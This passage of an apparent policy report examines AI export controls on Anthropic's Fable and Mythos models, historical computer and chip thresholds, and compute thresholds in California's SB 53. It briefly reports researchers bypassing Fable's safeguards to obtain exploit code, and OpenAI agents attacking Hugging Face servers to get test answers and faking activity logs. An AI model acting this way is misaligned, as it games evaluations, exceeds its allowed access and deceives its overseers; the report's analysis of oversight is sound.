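The letter did not explain the technical facts behind this fear, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained the same day. Anthropic later described them in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable's safeguards. The researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a separate worry that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners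 too closely linked to China.

Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in the Amazon report and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic chose the tests and had a strong interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check. The findings do not fully address the government's concern, because Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos, and officials could reasonably have feared that a better bypass would unlock the rest of that model's abilities.

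The legal objections were at least as serious. Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet and never receive the weights. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Mayer Brown points out that a bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if BIS already had that power. The firm accepts that the fear of diversion had a factual basis, but says it is unprecedented to use these legal grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

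BIS's general rule on remote access, written in November, put the licence requirement on the chips that data centres use rather than declaring remote access to be an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the old position but does not, on its face, entirely overturn it. The June letter relied on a much bolder theory.

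The Commerce Department lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. His letter did not mention Fable. He kept the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

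On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes his explanation, which refers to a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that, by its own account, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models for testing. Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

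### A name or a parameter

An order that names a model makes clear what it covers. Nobody had to estimate training compute or argue about benchmarks to determine whether the June controls applied to Fable 5. Such an order is also quick to impose and lift. The June controls lasted 18 days, while 4E091 stayed in the regulations for 22 months although nobody enforced it.

The order was nearly useless as a definition for everyone except Anthropic, though. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked whether the capability of concern was unique to these models, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what would persuade him to lift the order. A rival developer needed the same answers to know whether its next model was at risk. Under 4E091, it could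 have compared its training records with a published number four months before it had to comply.

The rivals seem to have responded to the order anyway. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group whose members it had disclosed to officials. An order to one company can thus influence a whole industry even when the government hasn't told the others what the rule is.

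Anthropic also had fewer protections than MetLife, which got a hearing before FSOC's final decision and could then challenge it in court as arbitrary and capricious. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the general statute that allows such review. A challenger must show a more basic fault, such as the department exceeding its legal powers. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, made that argument among others when it sued over the June letter.

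A general parameter would have treated developers more equally, but it would not have covered every model. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download, as Lawfare reported. An American entry like 4E091 would not have covered those published weights, and the letter to Anthropic did not cover them either.

Mayer Brown suggests a middle course. Once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could publish those features in the 0Y521 series, a holding category for items not yet on the regular list, where every developer could read them. BIS put the satellite-image software there in 2020. An entry normally expires after a year unless BIS extends it, so officials could act before settling on a permanent definition.

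Whoever writes the list would still have to choose which features define an item. A rule based on training compute could not have separated Fable from Mythos, because the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. It also could not have produced the compromise of 26 June, when the Commerce Department released the less restricted model first. Lutnick allowed that because he knew who would be using it.

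## How have export-control definitions been outgrown, avoided and disputed?

Exporters never had to apply the 10^26 threshold in entry 4E091, so nobody knows how well it would have aged. American export limits on computers have a much longer record. They also counted operations, but per second rather than in total, and the government had to raise them repeatedly.

### Supercomputers that became desktops

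The first limits on supercomputer exports listed machines by name. From 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest machines. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, reports that the American government did not publish the terms and that manufacturers came to regard its decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list of names with a performance threshold, defining a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) or more. Exporters calculated the rating from the hardware's design, so they did not have to run a test program.

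When President Clinton visited the manufacturer Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee urged him to lift the export limit because her company's workstations now exceeded it. His administration wanted a limit of 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would accept no more than 1,500.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, describes the later steps. From 1996, the figures below apply to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Military buyers in those countries faced lower limits until August 2000.

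| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase over the previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, four to eight times the supercomputer limit of ten years earlier. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and proposed indexing them, just as banks now want their asset thresholds indexed.

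From 1998, the president had to justify each increase in the limit to Congress by describing which computers were available abroad, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked the justifications. For the 2002 increase, the administration predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated near 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available within months. It named ten manufacturers, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The forecast had come from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase.

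The military part of the justification was even weaker. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) counted 172 military applications that had run on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and the president's August 2000 report discussed 22 of them. Forty-seven of the 172 had run on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the new limit freed for civilian buyers. Some of those applications might also have run on slower machines. But officials were raising the limit based on what companies could sell, and had largely stopped considering what buyers could do with the computers.

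### When can a threshold work?

Goodman and his co-authors had given the government a way to ask both questions. They argued that computer controls depend on three premises:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security need very powerful computers.
2. Some hostile or worrying countries have the skill to work on those problems.
3. The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

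If the first or second premise fails, there is no reason for the control. If the third fails, the control cannot work. The first and third premises together give a range for the threshold:

performance anyone can obtain < threshold < performance the dangerous uses need

The lower bound is the rating of the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically keep from a determined buyer. It depends on how many units manufacturers make, how large the machines are, how many dealers sell them, and what the countries of concern can build themselves. The upper bound comes from asking people who run military applications for the least powerful computer that can still produce useful results. A weather forecast, for example, must be ready before the battle.

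The study put the lower bound for mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research applications began at about 7,000, and a group of battlefield applications at about 10,000. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have met the test. The 1996 civilian limit of 7,000 was at the top of that range.

The range was already narrowing. The study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before 2000. Better software also reduces the computing power a task needs. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, below even the 1994 limit. New and more demanding uses can widen the range again, but only if they are dangerous enough to justify a control. The study therefore recommended a review at least once a year, yet the civilian limit stayed at 7,000 until 1999.

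GAO was not convinced that the lower bound was as high as the study claimed. In *Export Controls* (1998), it criticised the study for offering too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. In testimony the same month, it added that China, Russia and similar countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in those countries. This is a fair objection to the industry's argument about foreign competition, but a weaker one to the study, because the study's lower bound also covered American machines that reached other countries through ordinary dealers.

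McLoughlin and Fergusson report that a Russian nuclear weapons centre evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, and that a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence. In January 2002, American officials still had about 700 end-use inspections to carry out.

A follow-up study in 1998, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". It identified plenty of military applications, but fewer and fewer strongly met all three premises.

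### Clusters and the new metric

The 1995 study had warned that the third premise could fail if people learned to build powerful systems from parts whose export could not be controlled. By 2000 people had done so. GAO reported that they had linked readily available computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The fastest mass-market processors were then rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, so twenty of them at 3,500 each would total 70,000 on paper, and none needed a licence. One research centre in India, a country subject to the limit, already had a cluster.

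A cluster was not always a good substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, and in October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match stand-alone machines. The State Department nevertheless cited clusters as proof that the government could no longer control high-performance computing. Even if weapons designers still preferred supercomputers, clusters had made the limit useless as a measure of how much computing power a country could assemble.

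MTOPS was also becoming a poor measure of single machines. It depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved between processor and memory. Machines with the same rating could differ in actual performance by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) adds that the formula overrated systems built from ordinary processors and sometimes required secret design details that experts still could not agree on.

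In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a replacement, and the United States adopted it the following April (Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) is the official text). The new formula takes a machine's peak rate for additions and multiplications on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, and multiplies it by a weight:

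adjusted peak performance = weight × peak rate

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and were typical of traditional supercomputers. The new American limit was 0.75.

An ordinary server of the time had four processors, each performing 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Its rating was 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4, or 0.00624. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 processors of the same speed rated about 6.4, more than eight times the limit. A cluster of 1,024 of the servers linked by Ethernet would also have 4,096 processors but would still rate only 0.00624, because the rules rate a cluster on a standard network by its fastest server alone.

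Under the new metric, officials therefore stopped trying to control clusters and controlled only purpose-built machines, which had few makers and few buyers. By the Stanford test that was sensible, since they could not control clusters anyway. The change also freed a lot of hardware from licensing. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of 29 computers the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. GAO could not work out why officials had chosen 0.75, because they had not documented the steps.

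### Chips built to fit the rule

Computer makers mostly outgrew their limits by making better products. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made products specifically to fit them.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence under the new entry, 3A090, if it met two conditions together. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, and its processing score had to reach 4,800. Officials now call this score total processing performance, or TPP:

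TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying speed by bit length cancels out this advantage. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,992 either way.

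The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by failing one. It cut the A100's link speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. Slower links hinder training, where thousands of chips exchange results, but engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which rivalled leading American models when it came out in December 2024.

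In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped link speed from the definition. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded the old processing threshold or a new one for performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Covington's *US Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) explains that the density measure was meant to prevent workarounds, and that the rule also created a second class for less powerful chips. For data-centre chips the lines were:

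- *Full control*: TPP of at least 4,800, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- *Lighter control, with advance notice to the government*: TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 to 5.92.

The density limit closes a loophole similar to clustering. Without it, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each with a TPP of 2,300, and sell them as a set. To fall outside both classes now, each chip would need a density below 3.2, which requires an area of more than 718 square millimetres. Chips that size are close to the largest a factory can normally print, so the set would cost far more.

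Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs about 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, just under 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Covered in 2022 | Covered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Yes | Yes |
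| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | No | No |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |

The second rule made Nvidia cut processing performance much more than the first. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, while the H20 has only 15 percent of it and is much worse for training large models. But neither threshold covered memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. Memory speed matters when a model writes text because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory for each new token. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, the H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, can go through them at most 57 times a second, compared with 48 for the H100. The calculation is different when a chip serves many users at once, but memory speed often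 remains the bottleneck. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to write a lot of text, so the H20 is of some use in training too.

Whether this was gaming depends on what one thinks a threshold is for. Nvidia obeyed the published rule, and a company that sells a weaker chip because of a rule is doing part of what officials wanted. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, took a harder line, warning in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the threshold and it still enabled China to do AI, she would control it the very next day. Manufacturers under that threat can no longer rely on the published threshold, which removes the main advantage of having one.

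In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), one commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rules, and that other firms would either break them unknowingly or stop legitimate trade out of caution. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculations.

The government did not act against the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export that chip and any other that matched its memory or link speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

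President Trump went further in December 2025 and announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's TPP, with 25 percent going to the government. Under a January 2026 rule, officials would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule also required a laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and it limited a manufacturer's sales to China to half the volume it sold to American customers. In February Nvidia reported that the government had approved small amounts but that the company had not yet earned any revenue from them.

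Memory speed thus entered the written rules more than two years after the H20's design showed that it was missing. The H200 remained a controlled chip throughout, but officials changed how they would treat an application, which they could do without deciding that the chip had become less dangerous. As of August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, an unofficial online copy of the regulations, applicants still had to add up the TPP of the AI chips they wanted to export.

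### Intrusion software

Chip makers and officials argued over where to set a numerical threshold. Security researchers objected instead to the wording of a control that the Wassenaar members adopted in December 2013, because it described their own work.

The members were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" in two parts. The software had to be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to do one of two things:

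1. extract or change data on the device
2. alter the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

The list controlled products that create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software, but not the intrusion software itself. A traveller with an infected laptop therefore needed no licence.

Spyware fits this definition, but so does almost any working exploit, the code that researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. To prove that, an exploit has to defeat a modern device's built-in protections and make a program run instructions from outside. If an American researcher finds a flaw in a German company's software and sends the company an explanation of how to exploit it, the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software, in which case she would need a licence to send it. She would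 not need one to publish it for everyone, including criminals, because published technology is exempt, so the wording made the safer choice harder.

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed American rules that would have required licences for nearly all destinations, with presumptive denial for products that used secret, unpatched flaws. Sharing the technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States would have counted as an export. The bureau received more than 260 comments, most of them hostile. Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty. The bureau dropped the proposal, and in 2016 the United States sought to renegotiate the text with the other Wassenaar members.

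Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on most of the fixes in December 2017. The revised list exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. It also replaces the broad phrase about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which is what a spyware operator's console does. The United States put the controls into force in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, with a licence exception for most legitimate security work.

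The first definition failed because it covered only what the software did, and attackers and defenders do much the same things. The revised definition also took into account why people were sharing the information. This lets researchers work, but it also gives spyware developers a reason to describe their business as vulnerability disclosure, and officials then have to judge whether that description is true.

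### A list that every member must agree on

Updating the Wassenaar list was slow even when its members were on good terms. The United States raised its computer limit to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 without waiting for the other members, and State Department officials told GAO that this might make agreement on other controls harder. The members raised the list's limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS that December. American regulations reflected the change a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

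Consensus in the Wassenaar Arrangement became much harder to reach after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia has been a member since 1996, and the Arrangement has no procedure for expelling members. Western governments blame Russia for blocking new entries to the control list. Russia has an obvious interest in blocking them, since many would restrict goods its armed forces want.

Governments have responded by adding the same entries to their national lists without a Wassenaar decision. The United States did so in September 2024 for items including quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment. Its rule (Federal Register, 2024) rewards countries that have adopted equivalent controls with special treatment. Britain, France, Japan and others introduced similar controls. In September 2025 the European Commission updated Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation with items that the international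 groups had not formally adopted.

*Kevin Wolf Testimony*, by a former senior export-control official at the Commerce Department, argues for export-control agreements among the countries that produce a technology. The Wassenaar system dates from the 1990s and mainly served to stop the spread of weapons. Controls by one country alone are sometimes justified, but they eventually stop working as foreign competitors fill the gap. A small group of producers can also act faster than Wassenaar's 42 member states. But an agreement of this kind covers only the countries that join. The supercomputer arrangement between the United States and Japan had two members, and by 1990 several European firms outside it seemed ready to enter the market.

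## Does training compute still identify the most capable models?

American officials raised their export limit on computers seven times between 1994 and 2002 because ordinary machines kept reaching it. The threshold of 10^26 operations for AI models has not changed since Biden's executive order of October 2023, although chips have become cheaper and training methods have improved.

### The case for counting operations

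Heim and Koessler made the main early case for training compute in 2024, and much of it follows from the size of a frontier training run. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but no training run keeps its chips fully busy. Assuming they average 40 percent of that speed, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or some 32,000 H100s running continuously for three months. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

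A project of that size is hard to hide from whoever owns the chips, and the developer has to budget for it, so a start-up can't cross the threshold by accident. Most start-ups can't afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler therefore see it as an advantage that compute rises with cost. The EU's threshold of 10^25 protects start-ups less, since on the same assumptions a run of that size costs only about $14 million.

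The other argument for using training compute is that bigger training runs produce more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of AI models, calls training compute a useful proxy for capability. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But he meant all of a laboratory's computing power, including what it uses for experiments, while the laws count only what goes into a single model.

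Compute is still easy to measure, predictable, hard to hide and expensive. But the amount of capability a developer gets for each operation has changed since 2024.

### How many models will cross the thresholds?

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database and worked in three steps:

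1. They projected the total computing used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and they acknowledge that the weights are subjective.
2. They assigned 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users, research experiments and other work.
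3. They divided the training share among models of different sizes as developers had in the past. In 2023 about 90 percent of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

They then drew simulated models from each size group until the group's compute ran out, and counted those above each threshold.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
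|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The number of new models above a fixed compute threshold grows each year. That number would be much steadier under a relative threshold. A law covering only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, according to the median forecast.

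The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how concentrated the industry will be. Kumar and Manning vary the largest model's share of a year's training compute from 5 to 50 percent, and a larger share leaves less for other models. Their totals also differ from the number of models that any one law will cover, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe or the United States, while companies that modify a covered model may acquire duties of their own. Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from its own projections, that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

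The forecast of how many models will cross the 10^26 threshold may be too high. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been above the true figures. Developers rarely publish their own figures, so outside counts of models above the threshold depend on such estimates. If the estimates for other companies are also too high, fewer models have crossed the threshold than those counts suggest. Regulators would then have less work than they feared, but the threshold would miss some of the best models in the world.

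### The same ability for fewer operations

It is difficult to measure how quickly training becomes more efficient, because models soon reach top scores on most benchmarks and researchers replace the tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model that places many tests on one scale, with a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model. Researchers can then compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. The estimate from this work is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year:

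compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 6^t

If the training compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP now will require about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. The sixfold rate is uncertain, but even if the requirement fell only threefold a year, it would be a ninth of the American threshold after two years.

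The average also hides large differences between developers. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, after training it with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek released V3 that December. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for the Llama model, yet it did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published. The EU AI Act presumes that the Llama model has high-impact capabilities but makes no such presumption about V3. A fixed compute threshold can therefore cover a model that has fallen behind while missing a stronger one.

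Refinements after pre-training widen the gap between training compute and capability. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such refinements could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning added only about 14 percent to the number of operations in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with greater use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the acceleration.

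*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of AI progress to better algorithms. A rough calculation gives a slightly lower share. If training compute grows fourfold a year (2 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold (about 2.6 doublings), efficiency accounts for 2.6 of 4.6 doublings, or 56 percent. A law that counts operations would measure only the other 44 percent.

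### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10^26 operations to train, and that many used considerably less. According to backslashN, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. That makes it broadly comparable with California's count, which also includes later training and, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, any other material modification.

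Grok 3 counts as a frontier model in California because its training compute passed 10^26 operations in February 2025, but some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 do not.

The strongest models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, pointed out that the disclosure is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 operations. He reasoned that if the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient, a developer would now need about 10^26 to match it. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are right, a developer could soon train a model as strong as the one the Commerce Department put under export control in June and stay below the threshold in all three states.

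Anthropic remains a frontier developer if even one of its models took more than 10^26 operations to train. But a company with only efficient models, the best of which took 9 × 10^25 operations, does not have to give California a report on the model, a safety framework or notice of incidents, even if it earns billions of dollars a year. The threshold therefore still identifies the big laboratories fairly well, as long as each trains at least one enormous model, but it identifies their best models much less well.

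A relative threshold would not solve this. EconoTimes reported that David Sacks put the training compute of leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP. If he is right, a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that figure would start at 10^26 and miss the same Claude models. A lower fixed threshold of 10^25 would probably cover most of them, but with progress at sixfold a year, the tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of it.

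Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the efficiency of the training method. Larch, the invented developer, trained its model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If its methods were 36 times as efficient as those of two years earlier, the model's effective compute would be 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP by the older standard. Effective compute is a better guide to ability, but the efficiency gain is hard to estimate because developers keep their best methods secret and the figure may differ from one ability to another.

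### Computing at the time of use

A model also performs operations every time it answers a query. These operations don't count towards the thresholds because they don't change the finished model, but they can make its answers much better.

Processing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. If a model with 100 billion parameters gives a 500-token answer straight away, it performs 2 × 10^11 × 500, or 10^14 operations. If it first writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning, trying several approaches and checking its work, it performs about 10^17 operations, a thousand times as many, and may solve a problem it would otherwise have got wrong. Its training compute is the same in both cases. Users can also run many copies of a model at once and have them divide a task.

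If lawmakers counted the operations a model uses to answer queries along with those used to train it, a weak chatbot with enough users would eventually cross any threshold. Operations per query would measure ability better, but customers often choose how long a model works on a problem, and the developer can't know their choices before release.

The preamble to the EU AI Act counts the computation used to run a model toward training compute if it contributes to training. When a developer has a model write practice solutions and then trains on them, both the writing and the training count, but writing the same solutions for a customer does not.

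Under Kumar and Manning's assumptions, the share of AI computing used to train released models falls from 40 to 30 percent, so the thresholds will measure a shrinking part of the total. A second threshold in Biden's executive order partly addressed this by requiring reports on computing clusters above a certain speed, whether their owners used them to train models or to run them. Officials can learn from such reports who has a lot of computing power, but they would still have to find out which models run on it and what those models can do.

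### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident

About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face's servers in the summer of 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

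Snow was referring to the law's threshold for reporting incidents. His office later told Mission Local that the law does not require a report on every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Nobody was physically hurt, so the provisions on loss of control and stolen weights did not apply. The provision on deception came closer to applying, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But that provision excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. A test of hacking skill is arguably not designed to elicit deception, so officials could have read the provision more broadly, but they would still have had to find the increased risk.

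The definition of an incident was therefore enough to decide the case, regardless of how much compute OpenAI had used. Senator Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill also used a compute threshold of 10^26.

The compute threshold could still determine whether SB 53 covers a later incident. Its provisions on loss of control and deception apply only to frontier models, which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and someone died, those provisions would not require the developer to tell the state. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. If any of them involved a Claude model below 10^26, the compute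 threshold would have been a second reason the law did not cover it.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it. California published its own report in November, which the Governor introduced by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The report recommends that companies report more kinds of incidents and have verified plans for shutting their models down. It also proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor. California could adopt the wider incident reporting without changing the compute threshold, but the reports would still come only from frontier developers. The proposed baseline standards go further because they would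 apply to all AI companies, including those below the 10^26 threshold.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's system for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Missing an efficient frontier model works against that purpose, because the state loses information about the developments it most needs to understand.

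### Is a first filter enough?

Newsom had already objected to compute thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler answer this kind of objection by arguing that compute should only be a first filter, followed by tests of the model. Officials may require some precautions from the start, but they should be able to lift them if the model turns out to be harmless. Other rules can deal with dangerous specialised models, as Biden's order did by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

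This two-stage approach deals well with over-inclusion, since the developer of a weak model above the threshold has to notify the government and run some tests but may then escape the heavier duties. It works poorly for under-inclusion because a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. That mattered less in 2024, when the small models Newsom had in mind were specialised. By the end of 2026, some of the strongest general-purpose models were also below the American threshold.

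FSOC's numerical screen for financial companies could have failed in the same way, so FSOC kept the right to examine companies that the screen missed. The European Commission can likewise designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois gave their officials no such power, so officials there cannot designate a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to add other measures once compute became a worse proxy for risk. They suggested capability tests to identify the strongest models and user numbers to identify the most widely used.

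## How are modified, distilled and combined models counted?

Whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations depends on which operations are counted. Developers rarely build a model from scratch in a single training run. They run experiments, use older models to generate training data, refine the model with reinforcement learning and sometimes merge several models into one. Other companies then modify the released models.

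### What goes into the total

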